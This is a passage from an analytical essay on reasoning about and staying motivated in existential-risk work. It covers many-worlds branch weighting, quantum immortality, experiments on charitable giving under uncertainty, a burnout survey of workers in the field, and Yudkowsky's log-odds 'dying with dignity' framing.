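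Greaves also offers a better reason to take weight seriously. Many-worlds implies that every possible series of experimental results occurs in some branch, so no experiment could be evidence for the theory unless high-weight branches count for more. She admits that her argument linking concern to evidence isn't conclusive. But anyone who believes in many-worlds because quantum mechanics has passed so many tests is already relying on weight, and it would be odd to stop doing so when deciding how to act.

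### Counting branches

Moorhouse's essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* considers what would follow if each branch counted equally. In its simplified example, every world becomes ten worlds each day. Someone can choose between five hours at a spa today and two hours in ten days. By then there will be ten billion copies of her, so the later visit provides 20 billion hours of enjoyment in total. For the same reason, a one-hour dental procedure today is far better than a half-hour procedure in ten days, which would mean five billion hours in the chair.

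If value grows like this, the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the present, and one extra second at the end of civilisation could be worth more than all its previous history. Even with a small credence in many-worlds, this future value would dominate an expected-value calculation. This would be a far more extreme argument for survival than any based on how many people might settle space.

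But branches have no definite number, and Greaves gives three reasons why. Dividing the quantum state slightly differently can greatly change the number of branches without changing each outcome's total weight. The physics doesn't determine how finely to divide the state. And many quantum processes vary continuously, so they don't produce separate branches to count. A philosopher of physics told Moorhouse that the argument probably depends on counting branches, and that it fails if the total weight stays constant.

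Moorhouse answers that people don't have precise boundaries either, yet there can plainly be more of them tomorrow than today. The physicist Lev Vaidman, who calls weight a "measure of existence", says he doesn't feel his own measure and things would look just as bright to him however small it was. If an experience feels the same in a low-weight branch, it is strange for it to matter less. One commenter replied that weight isn't a property of the experience but is more like the number of people who have it, which utilitarians already multiply by the experience's value.

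This reply is the better one, though some strangeness remains. Counting branches would also have absurd results. The physicist Sean Carroll, who defends many-worlds, observes that a utilitarian who simply added up the value in every branch should spend all day in the basement measuring the spins of atoms, which would keep duplicating the universe without affecting anyone's life. Weighting the branches avoids this problem because the duplicates share the weight of the original.

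### Letting a quantum coin decide

If only the average over branches matters, it shouldn't matter how evenly survival is spread among them. Some people have nevertheless proposed making major decisions by flipping a quantum coin, so that humanity takes different paths in different branches and is less likely to perish in all of them.

In a deliberately extreme example from the debate about this proposal, a government has to decide whether to invest in AI and thinks investing is equally likely to be dangerous or protective. If it is dangerous, investing leads to a 98% chance of catastrophe and not investing leads to none. If it is protective, the figures are reversed. Suppose that the 98% is a branch weight, and that without a quantum coin the government would make the same decision in practically every branch. The table shows the share of branch weight in which humanity survives.

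| Decision | If investing is dangerous | If investing is protective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2% | 100% | 51% |
| Don't invest | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| Toss a quantum coin | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The overall chance of catastrophe is 49% in every row. The coin only replaces an even gamble between 2% and 100% of the weight surviving with a certainty that 51% survives. The chance that at least 40% of the weight survives rises from 50% to 100%, but so does the chance that at least 40% ends in catastrophe.

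Whether this is an improvement depends on how value varies with the share of branches in which humanity survives. The next table compares three possibilities, with a value of 100 if humanity survives in every branch.

| How value depends on the surviving share | Gain from raising the share from 80% to 80.1% | Gain from the quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 0.1 | 0 |
| In proportion to its square root | 0.06 | 14.3 |
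| Full value once 1% survives | 0 | 0 |

If value is proportional to the share of branches in which humanity survives, the coin adds no value, and lowering the risk is worth the same as in a single world. If value is proportional to the square root of that share, the first surviving branches add more value than later ones. Spreading survival more evenly then helps, and an ordinary reduction in risk is worth a little over half as much as in a single world.

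The last row is close to the view that what matters is that somebody survives somewhere. On this view, reducing risk from 20% to 19.9% is worthless, because far more than 1% of the weight survives either way. A small increase in the surviving share would be valuable only if nearly everything were already lost. Raising the share from 0.5% to 0.6% would add 10 units, compared with 0.1 if value were proportional to the share. And if a single surviving branch is enough, some people will almost certainly survive without any coin or any work on existential risk, because there are so many branches.

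A supporter of the coin compared this view to wanting at least one member of one's family to survive a disaster. That wish is understandable, but few people who have it would regard the other members as nearly worthless. Someone who thinks it especially good that humanity survives at all should perhaps also think it especially bad that a catastrophe happens at all, and the coin guarantees both outcomes in some branch. The people in the doomed branches lose as much as they would if theirs were the only world.

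Tossing a coin also means ignoring evidence. If the government were 60% confident that investing is protective, investing would give an average surviving share of 60.8%, while the coin would still give 51%.

### Whether the difference becomes certain

Many-worlds may look more encouraging to people who want to be sure of having an impact. In a single world, someone who lowers existential risk by one microdoom has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If many-worlds is true, she instead moves a millionth of the branches' total weight from catastrophe to survival, and people in that small part of reality are certain to survive a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed them.

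A lottery ticket is a good test of this reasoning. Price notes that a believer in many-worlds might play lotteries to make sure that one successor wins the jackpot, while the rest make trivial sacrifices. If a quantum process draws the numbers, a ticket with a one-in-ten-million chance certainly produces a rich successor, but that successor has only a ten-millionth of the weight. Hardly anyone would call the ticket a safe investment. The win is "certain" only because we now describe its small probability as a small share of the total weight.

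The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a similar example of a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time and lets a quantum coin decide, so that one successor studies each. Neither successor gets to study both, and it is hard to see why either should be satisfied. The person who worked on existential risk is in much the same position, because almost all her successors will live in branches where her work made no difference to whether humanity survived.

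Bed nets save a few people in nearly all the branches, while a microdoom saves everybody in branches with a millionth of the total weight. Someone who preferred bed nets in a single world because their impact was surer will probably still prefer them, because their impact reaches more branches. Harms also become as certain as benefits, so the treaty that averted catastrophe in 11 of 1,000 futures and caused it in ten others would definitely cause a catastrophe in branches with 1% of the weight.

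Even this kind of certainty is possible only when the uncertainty is about what differs between branches. If a safety technique rests on a mistake, it probably fails in every branch, so a researcher who doesn't know whether it works can't be sure she has increased the weight of the branches where catastrophe is avoided. She also can't be sure that many-worlds is true. She may still find it easier to care about a small share of reality than about a small probability, which is harmless, but her work is equally valuable either way.

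### Quantum immortality

Suppose a quantum measurement decides whether a gun instantly kills someone. Under the many-worlds interpretation, she survives in one branch and experiences nothing in the other. Some people, including the physicist Max Tegmark, conclude that she should expect to survive however many times this is repeated. If they are right, it might seem that we needn't fear a catastrophe either, since we will only ever find ourselves in branches where it didn't kill us.

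Miller and Turchin describe a puzzle for anyone who believes this. Before going to sleep, a man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he doesn't know. He will wake up only if he is right or if seven quantum coins all land heads. He has a 10% chance of being right and the coins have a one-in-128 chance of all landing heads, so if he wakes up, there is a 93% chance that his guess was correct. But if he is already certain that he will wake up, it seems he should be 93% confident of his guess before he goes to sleep, which is absurd. Similarly, someone who believes both in quantum immortality and in a high risk from AI might infer from her guaranteed survival that the risk was probably low all along.

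The simplest solution is to give up the claim that survival is certain. Before he sleeps, the man has about an 89% chance of dying, and his guess has a 10% chance of being right, which rises to 93% only once he wakes. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls the inference from many-worlds to certain survival a fallacy, and blames it on a misunderstanding of how probability works in a deterministic theory. The philosopher David Papineau objects that believers wrongly apply the survivor's 100% to the time before the experiment. Carroll adds that the branches where a person dies are as much a part of her future as the others, and that one successor's survival doesn't compensate another for dying.

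O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that these objections are less decisive than they look. What will happen is a different question from where I should expect to find myself, and a person who cares only about her own experiences may reasonably ask only the second. O'Brien imagines a society that learns that its fusion reactors should have destroyed the world long ago, and that it exists only in the rare branches where they didn't. People are terrified at first, but after some decades most of them stop worrying, which O'Brien takes as evidence that belief in quantum immortality suits human psychology better. The story is weak evidence at best, because it includes only the survivors' reactions and because people get used to many dangers that remain deadly.

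O'Brien also accepts that branch weight gives the right answer about what will happen, and limits the argument to the value people get from their own experiences. It doesn't apply to a person's concern for her family, or for anything else she cares about regardless of whether she lives to see it. So even someone convinced that she will always find herself alive has the usual reason to want fewer of the people she leaves behind to die.

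## Experiments on giving when success is uncertain

Many real people are like Alex, the imaginary donor who supports poverty charities to be surer of having an effect. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) offered a similar choice to a representative sample of 1,506 people from the UK, after registering their predictions. Participants earned 75 pence by filling in three questionnaires. They were then shown two charities and could keep the money or give some or all of it to one of them.

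One charity in each pair was a "sure thing" that provided bed nets, deworming drugs or cash. The other was a long shot that tried to prevent nuclear war, pandemics or disasters caused by AI. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes had 1,245 participants after excluding people who failed more than one attention or comprehension check. About 64% of them kept the money, 30% gave to the sure thing, and between 5% and 6% gave to the long shot. Among those who gave, 85% chose the sure thing.

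Later in the experiment, participants could earn up to 98 pence more, and each saw only one charity. This time 36% of those who saw a sure thing gave something, compared with 23% of those who saw a long shot. The gap is much smaller than in the first choice. There, people could give to only one of the two charities, so even someone who only slightly preferred bed nets had to give the long shot nothing. The 85% figure from that choice therefore exaggerates how much donors dislike long shots.

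It is also hard to tell how much of the gap is due to probability, because bed nets and nuclear diplomacy differ in many other ways. People who gave to a long shot tended to rate its impact more highly, so many of the others may have thought the sure things did more good. To isolate the effect of the odds, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes showed some participants descriptions that left out nearly everything else, but too few of these participants donated for the results to be conclusive.

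People also didn't seem to think the long shots were very unlikely to succeed. When 101 other people rated each charity's likelihood of success from 0 to 10, the three long shots averaged just over 4, and the sure things averaged between 5.9 and 7.4. These ratings aren't probabilities, but someone who thinks a charity has a one-in-a-million chance of success should rate it lower than 4.

### Who chooses the long shot

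Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes expected people to prefer charities that were certain to succeed if they disliked risk or unclear probabilities, were empathetic, or gave for the "warm glow" of helping. They expected numerate people, optimists and pure altruists to prefer charities with a low chance of success. None of these traits predicted which charity people chose from a pair.

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes measured attitudes to risk with a game in which participants opened up to 25 boxes, earning two pence for each, but lost everything if they opened the one containing a bomb. About 84% opened fewer than 13 boxes, a cautious choice. From further tests, they concluded that attitudes to risk have a negligible effect on the choice of charity, but this is too strong, because the estimated effect of each extra box has a standard error of half a percentage point. People who differ by ten boxes could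 therefore still differ by about ten points in how likely they are to choose a long shot, which would be a large gap when only 15% of donors chose one.

Among people who saw only one charity, the giving rate for long shots, relative to the rate for surer charities, was about 18 percentage points higher for pure altruists than for people with other motives. This fits the prediction but could easily be chance. It was the only one of 14 such comparisons to be significant at the 5% level, and Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes hadn't registered that form of the analysis.

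### Risk as an excuse

People who don't give when success is uncertain may dislike the risk, or they may want an excuse not to give. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, found a way to separate these explanations. She recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates and first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each of them valued as much as $10 for themselves. The median was $16. The main results exclude 42 students who wouldn't give up $10 even if the Red Cross got $30, and one whose answers were inconsistent.

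Exley then turned these payments into lotteries, with chances of winning from 5% to 95%, and asked what certain payment each student would accept instead. Sometimes the certain payment went to the same recipient as the lottery prize, and sometimes it went to the other one. A student choosing between a certain payment to the Red Cross and a lottery for the Red Cross gets nothing either way, so she has no reason to use the risk as an excuse. If she discounts the lottery only because she dislikes risk, she should discount it by the same percentage when the certain payment would go to her. The table gives the average value of a 50% chance of a payment, as a percentage of the same payment for certain.

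| Certain payment goes to | Lottery for the student | Lottery for the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| The same recipient as the lottery | about 50% | about 50% |
| The other recipient | about 60% | about 40% |

A student might value $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for herself. On these averages, she would value a 50% chance of that $16 as much as a certain $8 for the Red Cross, which should be worth about $5 to her. But when the alternative is certain money for herself, she would give up only $4 for the same 50% chance.

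Even a small risk could serve as an excuse not to give. Lowering the Red Cross's chance of getting the money from 100% to 95% reduced the value students placed on the lottery by 8% when they had nothing to gain themselves, and by 32% when they had something to gain.

If the students doubted that the Red Cross would get its winnings or use them well, that could explain why they marked down its lotteries, but not why they became more tolerant of risk when the lottery was for themselves. Exley also found that students who were more selfish when there was no risk were more likely to use risk as an excuse. A smaller version, in which 44 students chose between money for themselves and money for another student, gave similar results.

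Excuses may therefore explain some of the gap between 36% and 23% in the British experiment, since people who declined to give when success was unlikely kept the money. They are less likely to explain the 85%, because everyone in that group gave money away. Someone who decides that her chance of preventing a pandemic is too low and takes a better-paid job instead has more reason to question her motives. The low chance might still be a good reason to take the other job, even if it also suits her.

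When they had nothing to gain themselves, these students valued a 50% chance of helping about half as much as certain help, in line with expected value. They were not generally averse to risky donations at middling odds. But the sample was only 57 students at one university, who chose between small payments to a single familiar charity.

### One life for certain or a 10% chance of a hundred

The British participants had to judge the odds for themselves, but Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) gave participants exact odds in *The many obstacles to effective giving*. These participants imagined having $1,000 to donate. One charity would certainly save one life, and the other had a 10% chance of saving 100 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody. The second charity would save ten lives in expectation.

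The first study had 404 American participants. Some said where they would donate and others said which charity was more effective, on a scale from 1 (definitely the certain life) to 7 (definitely the gamble). Half of each group first read an explanation that the gamble would probably save nobody, followed by a calculation showing that it would save more lives on average.

Without the explanation, the average answer was 2.2 for where to donate and 2.8 for which charity was more effective. With it, the averages were 4.1 and 5.1. In a second study, with 199 people and a less forceful explanation, the average for where to donate rose from 3.1 to 4.3. The explanation made a large difference, but the average answer for where to donate still only reached about 4, which meant "unsure" on the scale.

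Caviola and colleagues attribute the change partly to correcting a false belief about which charity does more good. But the questionnaire asked which charity was "likely to save more lives", and nine times out of ten the charity that saves one life for certain saves more. Some participants may have understood the odds and taken the question literally. If so, the explanation clarified the question for them rather than correcting their arithmetic.

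Misunderstanding can't be the full explanation, because people who had read the explanation were still more willing to call the gamble effective than to donate to it. In the second study, participants also said how much they wanted their donations to do the most good for the most people. Among those who had read the explanations, people who wanted this more were more likely to choose the effective option in four of the other five tasks, which covered topics such as charities' overheads and disaster relief. There was no such correlation in the gambling task, where participants also trusted the experts least. They may have wanted to do the most good without agreeing that this means maximizing expected value, a claim philosophers also dispute.

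A separate sample of 181 effective altruists strongly favoured the more effective option in every task, whether or not they had read the explanation. Many must have already known the argument. None of these participants gave away any money in the gambling task, so we don't know whether the explanation would have changed real donations.

### Removing one threat or halving two

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed that people often reverse their preferences when the same problem is worded differently. In their best-known example, 600 people are in danger, and most participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, though both options save 200 in expectation. When the options were described by how many people would die, with 400 certain deaths in place of 200 lives saved, most chose the gamble.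 Caviola and colleagues asked only about lives saved, so a question about deaths might have made their gamble more popular.

People also give extra weight to certainty, which psychologists call the *certainty effect*. A change in probability that makes an outcome certain or impossible feels larger than an equal change in the middle of the range. Exley's results fit this pattern even when the students had nothing to gain. The first five percentage points of risk lowered the value of a lottery by 8%, and the next 45 lowered it by only about another 42%.

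The same effect may influence which precautions people take. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked what determines whether people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In their well-known vaccine problem, people find a vaccine more attractive if it gives complete protection against one of two equally likely strains of a disease than if it halves the overall risk.

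Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20%, with a 10% chance of a fatal pandemic and a 10% chance of a fatal nuclear war, and the two never happen together. One programme would eliminate the danger of a pandemic, and another would halve both dangers. Out of 1,000 futures, the first would prevent all 100 pandemics, and the second would prevent 50 pandemics and 50 wars. Both lower the total risk to 10%, but people will probably find the first more appealing because it removes one danger completely. This is sometimes called *pseudocertainty*, because people seem completely safe only if they ignore the risk of war.

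Being good with numbers may not reduce the effect much. In one comparison reported in a poster on vaccine choices (Silverstein, 2019), the effect was about as large in highly numerate people as in others.

Work on existential risk can rarely offer even pseudocertainty. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19.9% may feel less significant than it is, because it doesn't completely eliminate any danger. Someone might find it more satisfying to close off one small route to catastrophe completely than to make several routes slightly less likely, even if the total reduction is the same.

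### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

How much people care about a lower risk also depends on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the greater difference was between the last two, because survivors could rebuild. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They report 2,507 participants, though the samples they list add up to 2,485.

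In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Participants in the main studies ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Some participants read versions about zebras or sterilisation, or versions with extra information about the future. The table shows the percentage who chose the second difference, and so considered extinction uniquely bad.

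| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

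Most people responded as Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the smaller catastrophe, and neglect what would happen afterwards. The zebra version supports this explanation, since participants presumably feel less for the victims. The sterilisation version supports it less clearly, because the American result could be due to chance.

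The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, but half or more of the public still didn't. Only the promise of utopia produced a clear majority. In that version, any civilisation that survives is certain to have a long and wonderful future, which Thorstad doubts.

People who don't find extinction uniquely bad can still want to prevent it. They may be almost as motivated to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and many precautions against pandemics or nuclear war would help prevent either disaster. They have less reason to pay extra for precautions that would only allow a few people to survive instead of none.

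The last column comes from 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues suggest that judging extinction to be uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. But they recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups where Parfit's argument is familiar, so some may have taken up the cause before they came to that judgement.

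### Teaching people to multiply

A follow-up tested whether people would give extinction a higher priority if they thought in terms of expected value. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 participants, most of them American and 143 Chinese. American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but their median threshold for making its prevention society's highest priority was 30%. Among Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%.

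The answers depended a good deal on the question. When one American sample was asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, below law and order and above transport. Its rankings were more spread out than if people had chosen them at random, so many participants must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

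Coleman and colleagues also asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. People seem to accept that the risk can be lowered but doubt that somebody like them can do much.

Two experiments then tested ways to change people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 participants, half began by considering a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which they thought preventing it should become the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other issues, they did not give extinction significantly higher priority than the other half did.

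The second experiment had 568 participants, some of whom received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Coleman and colleagues then told them to use the method in their answers about extinction. Their priorities were practically identical to those of people without the training. The one clear effect was that trained participants thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5% instead of 12%.

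In the gambling task, by contrast, a few sentences explaining which charity to prefer made a large difference. The training taught people a method instead, and they had to apply it to a much harder problem by estimating the value of humanity's future themselves. Someone who considers only the people now alive won't reach the astronomical figures that make preventing extinction the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their results give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale from −3 to +3, the groups that received no intervention favoured preventing extinction by 0.5 in the first experiment and favoured the other issues by 0.7 in the second. The questions were nearly the same and both samples were American, so something other than the lesson in expected value changed the answers.

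### Smaller chances and longer efforts

The smallest stated chance of success in any of these experiments was 5%, in Exley's lotteries. That is 50,000 times the chance that somebody who removes one microdoom of risk will prevent a catastrophe. We can't assume that people would react to a one-in-a-million chance as they do to a 5% chance. Exley's students gave low chances too much weight, and one of her estimates implies that they valued a 5% chance at about 16% of the certain payment. At one in a million, people might exaggerate the chance even more, as buyers of lottery tickets perhaps do, or they might ignore it completely.

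The gambles also differ from the running example in what happens when the donor makes no difference. If the 10% gamble fails, nobody is saved, and the donor can regret not choosing to save a life for certain. If someone lowers existential risk from 20% to 19.9%, humanity will probably survive anyway, and she will never know whether she helped. Some people might find that easier to accept than a failed rescue because the outcome is good, while others might find it harder because they can't take credit for it. None of these experiments compared the two situations.

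These experiments also measured decisions that took a few minutes and cost the participants little or nothing. A person who works on existential risk has to decide again and again whether to continue, often after a project has failed or a better-paid job has come up. She may also have other reasons to continue, even if she would never donate 50 pence to a project that was unlikely to succeed. To find out how uncertainty affects that kind of commitment, researchers would have to follow people for years from when they first consider the work, including those who turn it down or quit.

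## What people who work on existential risk say keeps them going

People who have worked on existential risk for years can describe what keeps them going, though they aren't a fair sample of everyone who has tried.

Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who worked on existential risk, animal welfare or building the effective altruism community. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. He ran the survey for a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80,000 Hours, 2026) puts the number of respondents at about 80. Greenberg gives a range of 60 to 110 because some people skipped questions or dropped out.

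| Problem connected with the work | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent reported six problems. Just over half (52%) said the problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. With 80 respondents, the 45% figure has a margin of sampling error of about 11 points either way.

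Respondents were more than twice as likely to have trouble stopping work as to feel hopeless about it. One wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". However, the burnout figure may include some discouragement, since Greenberg notes that burnout can mean a loss of motivation as well as too much stress.

The survey also missed people who had already left the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people enter and half of them find the small odds of success demoralising. If 80 of those 100 leave within ten years, and only 20 of the others do, a survey of the 100 who remain will show that 20% are demoralised, compared with 50% of all who entered. People under strain are probably keener to answer questions about it, which may bias the results in the other direction.

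Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. Some of their patients start out excited, then live in a low-grade state of emergency, and later swing between frantic work and exhaustion. Others become hopeless when they realise the problem is harder than they thought. Because these patients sought help, their cases don't show how common these experiences are. But the cases suggest that some people who at first accept a low chance of success lose heart when their estimate of it falls.

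### Starting work and slowing down

Several respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple objected that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients return to activities they used to value without first deciding whether life has a point.

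This may well be how many people keep going, but it isn't evidence that they are lowering the risk, since a useless project could relieve anxiety just as well as a useful one. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, has the same weakness. Its author admits to feeling stressed and under pressure to act. For readers who feel too small for the problem, the page recommends writing letters, protesting and donating, and assures them that these actions have a real impact. Taking them may make readers feel better whether or not they have that impact.

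In the full interview, which 80,000 Hours also published, Rodriguez says that the ideas first excited her rather like good science fiction, and that she wants people to admire how hard she works. She traces some of her guilt to the belief that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference. She thinks it's more accurate to say that she is contributing to a larger effort, and that a few extra hours this week won't save the world. She finds it partly a relief that her chance of making the difference is small.

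Greenberg also likes to feel special, but he warns that people with this motive may compete to be the rescuer, like Jacinta at the pond. He mentions other motives, such as wanting to be a good member of a community or enjoying the intellectual challenge of making AI safe. None of these motives depends on how likely one person is to prevent a catastrophe, so a low probability needn't weaken them. But they don't lead people to the most useful work. Someone who loves hard puzzles may choose an interesting problem over a more important one.

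Greenberg's main advice is to slow down. Even Olympic athletes who care only about winning don't train at their limit every day. Somebody who works 40 hours a week for ten years does two-thirds more work than somebody who works 60 hours a week and burns out after four. Working the longer hours is better only if most of the danger falls within those four years, which some people who work on AI believe.

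He also recommends replacing guilt with motives such as curiosity or working with other people, which Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, calls "clean fuel". He admits that guilt often works, which is why people are afraid to give it up. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks first.

### Dying with dignity

These suggestions may not help someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to die out. In April 2022, Yudkowsky thought AI would probably kill everyone, and that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%" after rounding. He proposed that people in this situation aim to improve humanity's log-odds of survival rather than aim at survival itself. He called this dying with dignity. He published the proposal on April Fools' Day with a joking title, but a colleague confirmed that he meant both the pessimism and the advice.

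If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the probability of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to two in a million | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.058 |
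| 80% to 80.1% | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

Measured in bits of log-odds, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about 18 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, although each adds one percentage point and saves the same number of lives in expectation. A pessimist who measures her work this way can therefore feel that she has achieved something substantial, even in futures where everybody dies, because she still improved the odds.

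*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, named after Yudkowsky's research institute, gives the best short defence of the idea. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They could try to change their psychology, but that is very hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan is likely to work, but a false belief affects other beliefs and leads to bad predictions and decisions. Or they could change their goal, which distorts their choices less. Soldiers facing terrible odds do something similar when they resolve to fight to their last breath rather than convince themselves that a miracle will save them.

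A person who changes only her goal can still see the world accurately, but the new goal may not motivate her. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in reply to Yudkowsky, found the phrase "death with dignity" demotivating and depressing. One commenter said it felt like giving up, while others were relieved to stop pretending that they expected to win. Yudkowsky's colleague sensibly advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

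In a later essay, *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky describes how he copes. He thinks the character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and he refuses to be that character. He tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself. He also simply decides to stay sane, which he says involves not expecting himself to break down. He doubts that many people can copy him and offers his methods mainly to encourage readers to find their own.

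The second method is in some tension with the 2022 proposal, which promised a hundred dignity points to anyone who helped humanity gain one. That reward appeals to people who care about their own part in events, whereas the later essay tells them to care about the planet instead. A commenter on the essay added that someone who found meaning in hoping to leave a mark on the world needs to know what to do if there will be no world to mark, as well as how not to panic.

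### Where log-odds give the wrong answer

Log-odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises. If two projects start from the same probability and their effects on it are known, the one that adds more bits of log-odds also adds more percentage points, so measuring in bits ranks them correctly.

Measuring progress in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds of survival, can mislead people who don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose a researcher thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard, which gives humanity a 1% chance of survival, or moderate, which gives it a 50% chance. One project would raise the 1% to 2% but be useless if the problem is moderate. Another would raise the 50% to 53% but be useless if the problem is hard. On average, the first project adds half a percentage point and 0.51 bits, while the second adds one and a half percentage points but only 0.09 bits.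 A researcher who averages the bits will therefore choose the first project, even though the second raises the overall chance of survival more.

Averaging bits can also make a good gamble look bad. If the chance of survival is 1%, a project that is equally likely to raise it to 3% or lower it to 0.1% increases the average chance to 1.55%. But the project loses bits on average, because the rise adds 1.6 bits and the fall removes 3.3.

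In both cases, the researcher can avoid the mistake by averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds. She also has to use the probability that humanity survives everything, as Yudkowsky does, rather than score each danger separately. Halving a one-in-a-million risk from asteroids adds one bit to the log-odds of surviving asteroids. That is 17 times the score for raising humanity's chance of surviving AI from 50% to 51%, though the reduction in risk is 20,000 times smaller.

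A subtler problem arises when people weigh existential risk against other things they care about. Suppose someone thinks 0.058 bits are worth a year away from her family. She would then spend the year away to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 51%, but also to raise it from 1% to only 1.04%. Moving survival from one in a trillion to two in a trillion adds a full bit, but saves less than a hundredth of one present life in expectation. Anyone who treated bits as what matters would have no reason to stop making such sacrifices, however hopeless the situation became.

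Yudkowsky seems to consider the probability of survival when deciding how much to sacrifice, and to use log-odds to stay motivated. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when survival looked about 50% likely. At that level, doubling the odds raises the probability by nearly 17 points, compared with about one point if it starts at 1%. He later allowed himself to try a little less hard. Using the two measures this way is a good approach because it gives pessimists a sense of achievement without exaggerating how much they should sacrifice.

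### Acting for the futures that can be saved

Rodriguez copes differently with the thought that humanity may be doomed. She sets aside the possible worlds where nothing could have helped and those where there was never a problem, and acts as if she lives in one where people's efforts could matter. Ladish's phrase "play to your outs" suggests much the same attitude. In card games, outs are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player, and playing to them means playing as if one will come.

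Expected value reasoning supports this up to a point. Worlds where an action changes nothing add nothing to its value, so we can leave them out. But we still need to know how likely the remaining worlds are. A project with a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, in worlds with a total probability of 1%, lowers the risk by half a percentage point. A project with a 5% chance of success, in worlds with a total probability of 20%, lowers it by a full percentage point. Somebody who imagines herself in the first set of worlds will find the first project far more exciting, even though it lowers the risk by half as much.

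Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Whenever they meet bad news, they say they may as well assume it is false, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. If they make five such assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, they are planning for only 3% of possible worlds. He added that their plans are often harmful, because they dismiss every objection in the same way. His warning applies more to people who assume their favourite plan will work than to Rodriguez, who assumes only that some effort could help.

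Greenberg thinks anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that we don't need a high probability of success to feel hope. He compares the right attitude to that of a patient who is probably dying, accepts it, and does everything she can to improve her chances. The comparison works well for humanity as a whole but less well for one worker, because the patient may change her own odds considerably, while the worker may change everyone's by one in a million.

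In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, the blogger Ozy describes interviewees who find comfort in seeing AI risk as a much worse version of the mortality they already live with, since a car accident or cancer could always have killed them. This may make the fear easier to bear, but it doesn't give them a reason to reduce the risk.

### The same job described in several ways

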